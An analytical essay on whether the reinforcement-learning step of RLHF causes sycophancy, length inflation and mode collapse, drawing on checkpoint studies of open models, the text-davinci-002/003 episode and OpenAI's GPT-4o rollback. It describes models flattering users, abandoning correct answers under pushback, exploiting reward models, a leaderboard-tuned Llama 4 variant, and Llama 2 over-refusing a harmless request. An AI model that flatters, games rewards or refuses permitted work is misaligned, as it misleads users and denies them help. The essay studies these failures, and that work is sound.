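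Without strong limits, PPO can keep lengthening answers until they reach the maximum allowed length. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the average length under PPO approached that maximum. Answers stayed shorter under PPO with a KL penalty and under a version that used several reward models conservatively. The length analysis doesn't include best-of-n, so it can't separate the length that the reward favoured from the length that PPO added.

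### Comparing answers of equal length

Differences in length can also distort a comparison of sycophancy. Suppose that under both best-of-n and PPO, 20% of short answers and 40% of long ones are sycophantic. If half of the best-of-n answers and 80% of the PPO answers are long, the overall rates are 30% for best-of-n and 36% for PPO. The 6-point gap disappears when we compare answers of equal length.

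Researchers can check whether length explains a gap in sycophancy by sorting both arms' answers into length groups, as Singhal and colleagues did with rewards. They should still report the overall gap, because users see the longer answers. The comparison within groups only shows whether PPO leads to more flattery than best-of-n for reasons other than length.

Win rates need the same treatment, since a judge may also favour length. Singhal and colleagues ran PPO with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. When simulated judges compared answers with the starting model's, the resulting model won about as often as one trained with ordinary PPO.

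| Method | WebGPT: tokens | WebGPT: win rate | RLCD: tokens | RLCD: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 230 | 58% | 94 | 63% |
| PPO, length reward | 118 | 56% | 98 | 64% |
| PPO, length reward, no KL penalty | 167 | 53% | 163 | 51% |
| Longest of 8 | 141 | 48% | 117 | 52% |

The judges can't have responded to length alone. PPO with the length reward beat the longest-of-8 baseline by 8 points on WebGPT and 12 on RLCD, although its answers were shorter. Training on length seems to have improved the content as well. On Stack the two methods were nearly equal. The comparison still doesn't isolate RL, because PPO aimed at a target length and the baseline took the longest of eight answers. Best-of-8 with the target-length reward would be a fairer control.

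Controlling length doesn't remove overoptimisation. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, and quality still rose and then fell as the KL budget grew, so length can't be the only feature that training exploits. They suggest the penalty might even have made overoptimisation worse.

### Faults that may require training

Some faults are hard for best-of-n to produce, because it can only return answers generated by the reference policy. Suppose the reward model always ranks answers with a certain stock phrase first. For the phrase to appear in half of best-of-n's answers, it must already appear in at least 4.2% of the reference policy's answers with 16 samples, or 1.1% with 64. If a phrase appeared in less than 1.1% of a chatbot's answers before training and now opens most of them, best-of-64 alone can't explain the increase.

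The reward alone might still explain it, because the tilted policy can make a rare phrase common. Soft best-of-n can test for this.

The table lists several faults seen in trained policies, with the closest evidence from best-of-n.

| Fault | Evidence from trained policies | Best-of-n arm at comparable pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Lists and bold text | PPO produced more lists in the study by Eisenstein and colleagues | No; separate studies found growth under best-of-n |
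| Similar style across different prompts | PPO in the study by Kirk and colleagues | Best-of-16 didn't show it, but KL was not matched |
| Answers close to the length limit | PPO in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* | No |
| Longer answers despite equal rewards | PPO in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* | Not needed, since best-of-n would choose at random |
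| Repetition | Suggested by Singhal and colleagues for PPO without a KL penalty | No |
| Nearly unreadable text | Two PPO runs by Huang and colleagues, at about 50 and 85 nats | No; too far for any practical n |

The evidence on repetition is especially thin. PPO with the length reward did worse without a KL penalty, and Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty stops the policy from filling space with repetitive text. But they sampled all their answers with a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared and so could hide repetition caused by training. A test for repetition should turn off the repetition penalty in both arms and count repeated phrases.

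Unreadable text is the clearest example of output that best-of-n would not produce in practice, but it is not certain that reinforcement learning causes it. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO and two related methods to train Pythia 1B, the model in Huang and colleagues' failed PPO runs, on the same task. It also moved much further from its starting point than larger models did and began to overoptimise almost immediately. They didn't report text as broken as that of the PPO runs, but a small model trained hard on preferences can evidently go wrong without RL. An experiment on these extreme faults therefore needs an arm trained without RL as well as a best-of-n arm.

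## What checkpoints from each training stage can show

Every comparison so far depends on someone running the missing arm of the experiment. Some developers release a checkpoint of the model after each stage of training, so researchers can measure a fault at every stage and see where it appears without training anything themselves.

### What a difference between stages contains

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) compared checkpoints from each training stage of three open models. One was Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot from the Allen Institute for AI. It agreed with users' opinions 72.1% of the time after pretraining, 84.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 92.0% after training on preferences and 93.5% in the final version. The three later stages added 12.7, 7.2 and 1.5 points.

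These differences add up to the whole rise, but none of them isolates a cause, because the developers change the algorithm, data, prompts and amount of optimisation together from one stage to the next. The order of the stages also matters. A stage that starts from a rate of 92% can add at most 8 points, even if it might have added more to a model that started from 72%. Developers also usually release only one model per stage, so we can't tell from the series how much a second training run would have differed.

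Comparing checkpoints from each training stage is better for ruling out causes than for confirming them. If a fault is already at full strength before a stage begins, that stage didn't introduce it.

### Three open models on three tests

Besides Tülu 3, Yang and colleagues tested OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters, also from the Allen Institute) and SmolLM3 (3 billion, from Hugging Face). They used three tests of sycophancy:

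- In the rebuttal test, the model answers a mathematical or medical question, and the user then argues for a wrong answer, sometimes with an invented citation. The score is how often a correct answer becomes an incorrect one.
- In the opinion test, users describe themselves and their views on politics, philosophy or language research, then ask the model what it thinks. A model that ignored the user's view would score about 50%.
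- In the social test, users ask for personal advice or make questionable assumptions. The score is how often the model validates their feelings, avoids direct advice or accepts their assumptions.

| Test | Model | Pretrained | Supervised | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Rebuttal | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
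| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine rows, the supervised model scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score by an average of 4.2 points in four rows, three of which are for OLMo 3. Across all nine rows, it raised the score by an average of only 0.3 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

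The 92% figure makes the preference stage look less important than it sometimes was. It comes from the opinion test on Tülu 3, where the model scored 84.8% before preference training and 92.0% after it, and 84.8 is 92% of 92.0. But the pretrained model already scored 72.1%, so preference training supplied 7.2 of the 19.9 points gained after pretraining, or 36%.

Averages also hide changes in the kind of sycophancy. The social score for OLMo 3 rose by 4 points in the preference stage. On posts where online readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, however, the model validated the writer's feelings 13.6 points more often and accepted the writer's account of the situation 17.2 points less often. (The social score in the table includes the first of these measures and leaves out the second.)

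The rebuttal scores are also hard to compare between checkpoints, because the test counts only questions that the model first answered correctly, and those differ between checkpoints. For Tülu 3, supervised training appears to lower the score from 59.0% to 50.9%, but the rate rose from 61.2% to 79.6% on medical questions and fell from 54.6% to 27.6% on mathematics. The published rates imply that mathematics made up about a third of the pretrained model's tests and more than half of the supervised model's. With the pretrained model's mix of questions, the supervised model would have scored about 62%, a rise of 3 points instead of a fall of 8. The fall during Tülu 3's preference stage is more reliable, because the rate dropped on both subjects.

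Skipping a checkpoint can mislead in the same way. SmolLM3 had an extra training stage on reasoning data between pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and its rebuttal score after that stage was only 24.5%. Supervised fine-tuning then more than doubled the score to 53.4%, but the table skips the intermediate checkpoint and so shows a fall from 65.9%.

### How firmly a model holds its answer

The rebuttal test records whether an answer changes, which depends on two quantities. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured them separately in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and read the probability of each option directly from the model.

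Let $a$ be the model's own answer, $x$ the option that the user suggests, $p_0$ the probabilities without the suggestion and $p_s$ the probabilities with it. Then

$$\text{lead} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(x)}, \qquad \text{push} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(x)} - \log\frac{p_s(a)}{p_s(x)}$$

The lead measures how strongly the model prefers its answer to that option, and the push measures how far the claim moves the model toward that option. The model can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

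Suppose a pretrained model has a lead of 2, so it gives its own answer 7.4 times the probability of the suggested one. A push of 3 from the user's claim makes it switch. After further training, the lead is 6 and the push is 4, so the model keeps its answer. The flip rate on such questions falls from 100% to zero, which makes the model look less sycophantic even though the user's claim now moves it more.

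Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model families, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. Training after the pretrained stage multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20, while accuracy on most of the question sets changed by only a few points. The researchers therefore sorted each checkpoint's correct answers into five groups by lead and compared checkpoints on answers with similar leads.

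Log-odds comparisons between checkpoints can mislead because sharpening a policy, as lowering the sampling temperature does, multiplies all log-odds by the same factor. Halving the temperature doubles both the lead and the push, so the model flips on the same questions. But when the original and sharpened models are compared on answers with the same lead, the sharpened one can look more easily influenced, because its push has doubled on answers that used to have half that lead. An increase in push after training may therefore be partly due to sharpening. Sharpening can't change the overall flip rate or the order in which a model ranks its sources, so those results are more reliable.

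### Claims in the prompt and objections in conversation

Every pretrained model that Yao and colleagues tested moved towards an option when someone in the prompt claimed it was right. The relative influence of different sources was also much the same in the pretrained models as in their released versions. For example, a professor's claim generally moved the pretrained models more than a claim from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues chose ten such comparisons and checked them in five pairs of pretrained and released models on four datasets. In 196 of the 200 cases, the same source had more influence on both models in the pair.

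"Deference" may be too strong a word for much of this effect, because just mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. In the pretrained models, the professor or the user added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of a mention. By the final version, that addition had grown to between two and four units in three model families, but it had hardly changed in the models built on Llama 3.1.

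The result was different in conversation, when the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or another answer. The three pretrained models that could be tested this way gave up no more than 20% of their answers in nearly every group. The released models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones. Sharpening can't explain this difference, since it doesn't make a model change its answers more often.

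When the user's second message named a wrong answer, the models trained beyond pretraining switched to it on 61% to 100% of questions. When the same sentence came before the question, they switched on only 12% to 52%. Several models switched away from their firmest answers almost as often as from their least firm ones. Qwen2.5 Instruct still switched less often when its answers were firmer, and it switched on only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

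The stage responsible also varied between models. In Tülu 3, the supervised checkpoint gave in to the bare objection most often, and preference training reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, an earlier relative of OLMo 3, the rate rose at every stage. Yao and colleagues conclude that training after the pretrained stage causes models to give in during conversation, but they can't say which ingredient of that training is responsible.

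### Why studies of the same stages disagree

The idea that sycophancy comes before RLHF isn't new. According to Yao and colleagues, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. But the blogger nostalgebraist later ran one of the same opinion tests on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy.

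Yao and colleagues think much of the disagreement arises because studies use one name for two behaviours. Perez and colleagues measured agreement with a view in the prompt, whereas many later studies measured what happens when a user objects to an answer. The distinction helps, but it doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because studies of very similar behaviour also disagree.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 3 on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. After a correct answer, the user challenged the model with one of 11 messages, such as "That's wrong! Try again." The model gave up 12% of its correct answers after supervised training and 32% after preference training. The supervised model's score was therefore 38% of the preference-trained model's. On the rebuttal test that Yang and colleagues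 gave to the same two stages, it was 95%.

Differences between the tests could explain this. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that argued for a particular wrong answer, and the supervised model already gave way to 60% of them, which left less room for a rise. Blank and colleagues used challenges that named no alternative. They also used only questions that every model in their study had answered correctly, so a change in the mixture of questions can't account for their result. However, both studies found that preference training slightly reduced how often Tülu 3 gave way.

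Blank and colleagues then trained new models to find the cause of OLMo 3's sycophancy. In about half of OLMo 3's preference data, a large model (Qwen3-32B) wrote every preferred answer and a small one (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote every rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one on their test. Training on this half alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones, the rate was 0.6%, compared with 12% before preference training.

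Few of the preferred answers were openly sycophantic. An automated judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of them and in 6.4% of the rejected answers. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs didn't reduce the sycophancy. The model seems to have learned it from small differences spread over the whole dataset.

This weakens another argument that Yang and colleagues make. They extracted a direction associated with sycophancy from each model's internal activity and scored the training data against it. Supervised and preference data scored about equally per example, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many supervised examples. They took this as a sign that supervised training gives more exposure to sycophancy. But in preference training, a model learns from the contrast between two answers, so the number of examples and their average score are poor measures of what it learns.

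Studies disagree most sharply about how training changes a model's tendency to follow claims in the prompt. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions and found that four of five pretrained models almost never followed them. In OLMo 2, the share of correct answers that flipped rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after supervised training. Yao and colleagues instead found that pretrained models switched answers more often than their later versions in response to a user's plain suggestion. Four of the model families appear in both studies.

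How firmly models hold their answers can't explain the low rates that Gupta and colleagues found, because pretrained models hold theirs less firmly and should therefore change them more often. The choice of cues might explain the low rates. Their average covers seven kinds of cue, including misleading worked examples and a false record of the model's own earlier answer. The final OLMo 2 model followed the false record about 99% of the time. A false record resembles a conversation more than a claim in the prompt does. The user's explicit suggestion, the cue closest to the one Yao and colleagues used, also left the clearest trace in the pretrained models' internal activity.

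Yao and colleagues list other 2026 results, which are mixed. Genadi and colleagues found that pretrained models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half of their answers after a bare challenge, far more than the larger ones Yao and colleagues tested did. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that an internal direction for sycophancy appeared very early in OLMo 3's pretraining. De Marez and colleagues found that instruction tuning mainly made models firmer, which fits the growth in the lead. Pretrained models are hard to test in conversation because they have not learned to take turns, and studies handle this differently.

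### These stages test preference training, not RL

The preference stages in these series train on answer pairs without reinforcement learning, so they are not RLHF in the sense used here. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 used DPO, and SmolLM3 used the related anchored preference optimisation. The studies therefore test whether preference training causes sycophancy, and PPO could cause more or less of it than these methods do.

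The two claims are related in theory because DPO treats $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward, an expression that comes from solving the tilted-policy formula for $r$. With the same pairs and a perfect fit, DPO and RLHF would therefore end at the same policy. A rise in sycophancy under DPO is a reason to expect one under PPO, but it can't show what an actual PPO run would add. The 2022 result from Perez and colleagues is more relevant because it concerns RLHF itself, but comparing models with and without RLHF can't isolate the algorithm's effect.

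OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 went through reinforcement learning after DPO. Yang and colleagues and Blank and colleagues both describe this stage as RL with verifiable rewards, such as a program's check of a mathematical answer. If all the rewards were of this kind, none favoured agreement with users. Yet OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came in this stage. The same stage made little difference on the objection test that Blank and colleagues used.

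OLMo 3's rise in agreement from 81.8% to 93.5% could be a real effect of RL on unrelated prompts, or it could be sharpening. If the model had started with an 81.8% probability of agreeing on every opinion question, and each answer depended on a single token, lowering the temperature to about 0.56 would have produced the whole rise. That probability varies across real questions, so sharpening would probably explain less than the whole rise. Testing both checkpoints at equal entropy would show how much it explains. Researchers should also check which rewards the stage used, because even a small share of reward from a model that judges conversation would change the interpretation.

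Tracing a fault to supervised training doesn't rule out RLHF as its original cause. Yang and colleagues point out that much of the supervised data for these open models was written by frontier models that had already gone through preference training. A supervised model could therefore have copied a fault that RLHF first produced in another company's chatbot.

### The arm that would test RL

Open checkpoints are a good starting point for testing RL because the supervised model, preference pairs and prompts are already public. For OLMo 3, researchers could train a reward model on the pairs that DPO used, then freeze it. They could use this reward model for best-of-n, one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning and PPO, all starting from the supervised checkpoint and using the same prompts. Comparing PPO with the existing DPO model would also show whether the choice of preference method matters.

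On the objection test, the supervised OLMo 3 model gave up 12% of its answers and the DPO model gave up 32%. Suppose we matched the amount of optimisation and found that the model fine-tuned on selected answers gave up 30% and the PPO model 31%. The preference data would then account for nearly all of the rise from 12%. If the figures were instead 18% and 31%, most of the rise would have come from the RL stage.

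Best-of-n alone could mislead here. Only 4% of OLMo 3's preference data is multi-turn conversations, so the reward model would have been trained on few replies to an objection. It might score them badly or almost at random, and best-of-n would then barely change the rate. PPO might still raise the rate through what the policy learned on other prompts, as DPO apparently did. The fine-tuned model is the fairer control because it also has to generalise.

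OLMo 3's final stage needs a different control because no program can check an opinion, so best-of-n with verifiable rewards can't select answers on the opinion test. Researchers could instead sample answers to the RL stage's prompts from the DPO checkpoint, keep those that pass that stage's checks, and fine-tune the checkpoint on them. If agreement with users' opinions again rose by about 12 points, the policy-gradient update would not be needed to explain the increase.

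## Why claims about deployed chatbots rarely meet these controls

Most complaints about RLHF concern commercial chatbots, whose developers seldom release a checkpoint from each training stage. Outsiders can test the finished model but must rely on the developer's account of how it was trained. In 2022, many people blamed RLHF for the behaviour of a model that OpenAI had trained by another method. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic version of ChatGPT, but both that version and the one it replaced had gone through reinforcement learning, so comparing them does not isolate its effect.

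### The model that had no RLHF

In 2022 a pseudonymous researcher called janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF*, an online post about text-davinci-002, a language model that OpenAI offered to programmers. Mode collapse is when a model keeps giving the same few outputs even though many others would do as well. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

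janus later withdrew the explanation in the title. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, several credible sources had told janus that OpenAI didn't train the model with RLHF. By then janus had spent months discussing its odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, and none of them had objected. The observations still stood, but they were observations of some other training method.

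The mistake was easy to make. In its announcement of the InstructGPT models, OpenAI wrote that it used RLHF to make its models safer and more helpful. janus eventually found a side note in which OpenAI added that the versions available to customers used a "similar but slightly different" method. RLHF also seemed a satisfying explanation because people expected reinforcement learning to make a model's output less varied.

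OpenAI then published an index of its models. The original page is gone, but *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) repeats its descriptions. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with a method it called FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. FeedME is close to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, except that people, rather than a reward model, select the answers. OpenAI trained the next model, text-davinci-003, with PPO against a reward model.

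In a later discussion, some participants said they would still call FeedME a form of reinforcement learning if OpenAI repeated it with fresh samples, but another found that usage very confusing. The post *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* accuses the company of misleading readers for ten months of 2022. One commenter argued in reply that OpenAI told no explicit lie, although it did little as an organisation to correct the misunderstanding.

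### Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003

The two models seem suited to a direct comparison, since one was trained on selected answers and the other with PPO. Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, compared them by measuring how evenly each spread its probability over the possible numbers (its entropy). On janus's first prompt, text-davinci-003 didn't collapse onto 97. Across four prompts, the pretrained model didn't consistently have higher entropy than the two fine-tuned models. The researchers concluded that mode collapse was more common in the supervised model than in the PPO model.

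One suggestion is that the KL penalty in RLHF, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks, preserves variety in the model's outputs. But in the InstructGPT recipe, as Ouyang and colleagues describe it, the penalty is for moving away from the supervised model. If supervised training had already reduced the variety, the penalty would help keep it low.

A second possible explanation for text-davinci-003's varied answers is further training on pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues combined this with PPO in the models they call InstructGPT, because PPO alone had made the models worse at some public language tests. If OpenAI did the same for text-davinci-003, comparing it with text-davinci-002 would provide only weak evidence about PPO itself.

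A commenter who had written poems with both models reported the opposite result. text-davinci-002 readily changed topic and form, while text-davinci-003 produced verse that all sounded like a greeting card. The commenter noted that next-token entropy can miss this narrowness, since a model may vary its wording and still produce the same sort of poem every time. Both observations could be right, because Conjecture's test covered only a handful of prompts, most of them about random numbers.

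Even a clear difference between the models would not isolate the effect of PPO, because the highly rated samples may have come from a model trained with RL. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, said that the samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few, if any, from base models. According to a Chinese copy of the index in CSDN's *GPT3.5, InstructGPT和ChatGPT的关系*, FeedME used the best completions from all of OpenAI's models. Neither source specifies how many of those models were trained with PPO.

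Suppose half of the rated samples came from an RL-trained model that answered "97" 80% of the time, and the rest came from models that did so 1% of the time. All the numbers are equally good answers, so labellers would have no reason to rate them differently. A model that copied the samples perfectly would answer "97" about 40% of the time. RL would be the source of this collapse even though the model itself was trained without it.

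The Conjecture researchers doubted this explanation because text-davinci-003 hadn't collapsed, which suggested to them that samples from RLHF models generally don't show collapse. But text-davinci-003 came later, so it can't have supplied samples for text-davinci-002, and OpenAI's earlier RL models may have behaved differently.

The two models may also have learned from different data, even if they were trained by the same method, because OpenAI generally used the best datasets available at the time, according to the index. The Conjecture researchers first used davinci, the original GPT-3 model, as their starting point, until readers told them that text-davinci-002 came from a newer model. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) identifies that model as code-davinci-002, whose training data included billions of lines of source code. A commenter soon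 reported that OpenAI was withdrawing access to code-davinci-002, which would make the comparison hard to repeat.

People made the same kind of attribution to credit RLHF. In a discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant claimed RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. But ChatGPT also had a newer pretrained model and supervised tuning. A reply called the difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 real but modest.

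### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that ChatGPT flattered them and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described several changes that the company had tested separately and then combined. It listed better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, "among others".

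One of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. It called all this an early assessment.

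OpenAI's account is mainly about the reward. In the company's standard process, a pretrained model goes through supervised fine-tuning and then RL with several reward signals. The faulty update and the version before it both went through RL, so comparing them can't show what RL adds. Best-of-n sampling with the new combination of reward signals might also have produced more sycophantic responses.

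An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately could have this effect together. The primary reward scores a correction 1 point above agreement, while the feedback signal scores agreement 2 points above a correction. The total reward is a weighted average of the two. The reference policy agrees half the time. The feedback signal's weight starts at 0.2, and two changes to training each raise it by 0.1.

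| Training changes | Weight of feedback | Agreement's lead in total reward | Agreement under best-of-4 | Agreement under the tilted policy, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | −0.4 | 6% | 31% |
| Either one alone | 0.3 | −0.1 | 6% | 45% |
| Both | 0.4 | +0.2 | 94% | 60% |

Under best-of-4, neither change has an effect by itself, but together they raise agreement by 88 percentage points. The tilted policy changes more gradually. The new weights make both methods more sycophantic, but the two columns use different amounts of optimisation, so they don't show which method is worse.

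Nathan Lambert, who wrote the RLHF textbook, gives RL a larger role. He writes in *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course that the feedback signal overpowered the primary rewards under RL, and his intuition is that RL always optimises whichever objective is easiest to move. That may be true, but selection does something similar. Suppose two equally weighted reward signals vary independently and normally across the reference policy's answers, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Best-of-16 raises the first by 0.8 points and the second by 3.2. The tilted policy's gains have the same one-to-four ratio. Lambert's intuition would distinguish RL from selection only if actual training favoured the easier signal by more than this ratio.

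Changes to the system prompt can also affect a chatbot's behaviour. Before OpenAI gave its second account, MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* pointed to a change in the system prompt as a possible cause of the problem. OpenAI's accounts don't list such a change among the causes, but the company edited the prompt on Sunday as a remedy. Someone who tested ChatGPT on Saturday and again on Monday morning could therefore have seen different behaviour from the same weights.

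Some news reports made OpenAI's explanation sound more certain than it was. The Decoder wrote that the memory feature had made the effect even stronger, without mentioning that OpenAI had no evidence of this in general. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, said the company attributed the sycophancy to overtraining on users' short-term feedback. This is close to OpenAI's first account, but the second account describes a combination of changes.

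OpenAI could investigate the combination further, but outsiders can't. The three changes it named can be switched on or off in eight combinations. Testing the old version, each change alone, and all three together covers five of these and leaves out the pairs. To separate the effects reliably, OpenAI would need several training runs of each combination. All eight would still use RL, so measuring RL's contribution would require eight more arms that used the same rewards without RL.

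### What outsiders don't have

The name of a chatbot doesn't always identify the model. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, all under the same name. A user who inspected ChatGPT's web traffic soon after its launch found the model name "text-davinci-002-render", although OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT with PPO. According to Lambert, Meta advertised the second-highest score on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, for its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025, but the score came from an experimental version. Meta had tuned that version for the leaderboard's voters, with long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. The released version ranked far lower.

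Once researchers know which model they are testing, they still lack most of what a controlled comparison needs.

| What the comparison needs | text-davinci-002 and 003 | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| The model just before RL | OpenAI did not say which model PPO started from | OpenAI described the supervised stage only in general terms |
| The reward model | OpenAI described its training data in one phrase | OpenAI named some reward signals but not their weights |
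| The training prompts | May differ between the two models | No description |
| The number of training runs | Not stated | Not stated |
| Decoding and system prompt | Users chose the decoding settings | OpenAI changed the system prompt during the episode |
| Best-of-n with the same reward model | None | None |

Without the reward model, outsiders can't tell whether a flattering answer earned a high score or came from something the policy learned on other prompts. They could run their own best-of-n arm with a public reward model, but it might rank answers differently from the developer's. If the developer kept training the original reward model alongside the policy, even the final version might not reproduce the scores used during most of the training.

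Unlike outsiders, OpenAI could randomly assign users to the old or new version. Before the release, it ran an A/B test on a small number of users, who seemed to like the update. The test measured ratings, preferences and usage, so flattery could have improved the result. Random assignment also can't separate the effects of the changes within an update, since everyone in the test group gets all of them.

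After the episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to explain the known limitations of future updates. A sycophancy rate in a system card (the document in which a developer describes a model's safety testing) can show how often the finished model flatters people. But it doesn't show how the supervised model would have behaved with best-of-n, which the comparison also requires.

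A developer could publish the missing rejection-sampling comparison without releasing any weights. It would run best-of-n on the supervised checkpoint, using the reward model from training, and report the sycophancy rate at several values of n alongside the rates for early RL checkpoints. Both methods would then start from the same model, unlike in the Claude 2 study by Sharma and colleagues. Outsiders would have to trust the measurements, as they already have to trust the developer's description of its training.

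### Does RLHF get the blame out of habit?

Lambert thinks people often blame RLHF for developers' choices about what to train for. His example is a Llama 2 chatbot that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program, saying it couldn't help harm Linux processes "or any other living being". Lambert attributes such refusals mostly to an overly cautious period in AI development, when safety was one of the qualities developers could really steer with RLHF.

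Llama 2's history gives some support to this view. Meta added PPO only for the fifth version, so the final chatbot's tendency to refuse a request could have begun in an earlier one. To find out, researchers would have to test the earlier versions with the same system prompt, since a prompt that stresses safety can also cause refusals.

Lambert does place some blame on RLHF. He calls RL a very strong optimiser, describes how it turns biases in preference data into chatbot habits, and says that the method earned its bad reputation through failures of style. But he uses the term "RLHF" broadly, counting among its successes the gains in mathematics and coding that Tülu 3, OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 made through preference training without reinforcement learning. Neither gains nor faults in models trained this way are evidence about the RL step.

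The opposing view is that evidence from many assistants still matters, even if no single case is well controlled. Suppose nine of ten RLHF-trained assistants from different companies flatter their users, compared with two of ten pretrained models. If the models were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance in only about one in 200 studies. A peculiarity of one company's data or system prompt would also be unlikely to explain all the cases. Deployed chatbots are also much larger than the models in most controlled experiments, and they are what the public uses.

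This argument is good evidence that something in the training after pretraining promotes flattery. It is much weaker evidence about RL, because the assistants share more than RL. Their developers may all have used raters who like agreement, or supervised answers written by one another's chatbots. If such preference data made 90% of assistants flatter people with or without RL, we would also expect to see nine out of ten. We can't distinguish the two explanations by surveying more RLHF-trained assistants. Including assistants trained on similar preferences without RL could help, although the companies would still differ in other ways.

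The GPT-4o episode provides stronger evidence than most observational data because the behaviour changed soon after an update and OpenAI then restored the earlier version. Users, the interface and the questions people ask probably changed little over those few days, so it is reasonable to say that the update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. That conclusion is about the combined effect of everything OpenAI changed in the update, including the reward, and not about the effect of RL, which was not one of the changes.

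### What a writer can say at each level of evidence

| Evidence | Wording that it supports |
|---|---|
| Tests of a chatbot whose training is unknown | "This chatbot accepted the user's false claim in 30% of our tests." |
| The same tests, and the developer confirms RLHF for this exact model | "The fault appears in an RLHF-trained model." |
| Similar results for many such models | "The fault is common among RLHF-trained assistants." |
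| A change after an update that disappears when the developer reverses it | "The update made the chatbot more sycophantic." |
| Checkpoints from before and after the RL stage | "Sycophancy rose during the RL stage." |
| Best-of-n increases the fault in the supervised model | "Selecting answers with this reward model is enough to increase the fault." |
| RL exceeds best-of-n across several runs, with the other conditions matched | "Training with RL added more of the fault than selection did." |
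| RL also exceeds a faithful distilled arm under the same conditions | "The RL step caused part of the fault in this experiment." |

The title of janus's first post failed at the second level because OpenAI had not trained that model with RLHF. "Mode collapse in text-davinci-002" would have described the observations without a claim about training. After the index appeared, a writer could add that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on demonstrations and highly rated samples, some of which might have come from RL-trained models.

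A careful description of the GPT-4o update would be "OpenAI believes that several changes, including a new reward signal from user feedback, together made the model more sycophantic." This wording attributes the explanation to OpenAI and the effect to the combined changes. "RLHF made ChatGPT sycophantic" leaves out both details, and readers could wrongly infer from it that the previous version had no RLHF.

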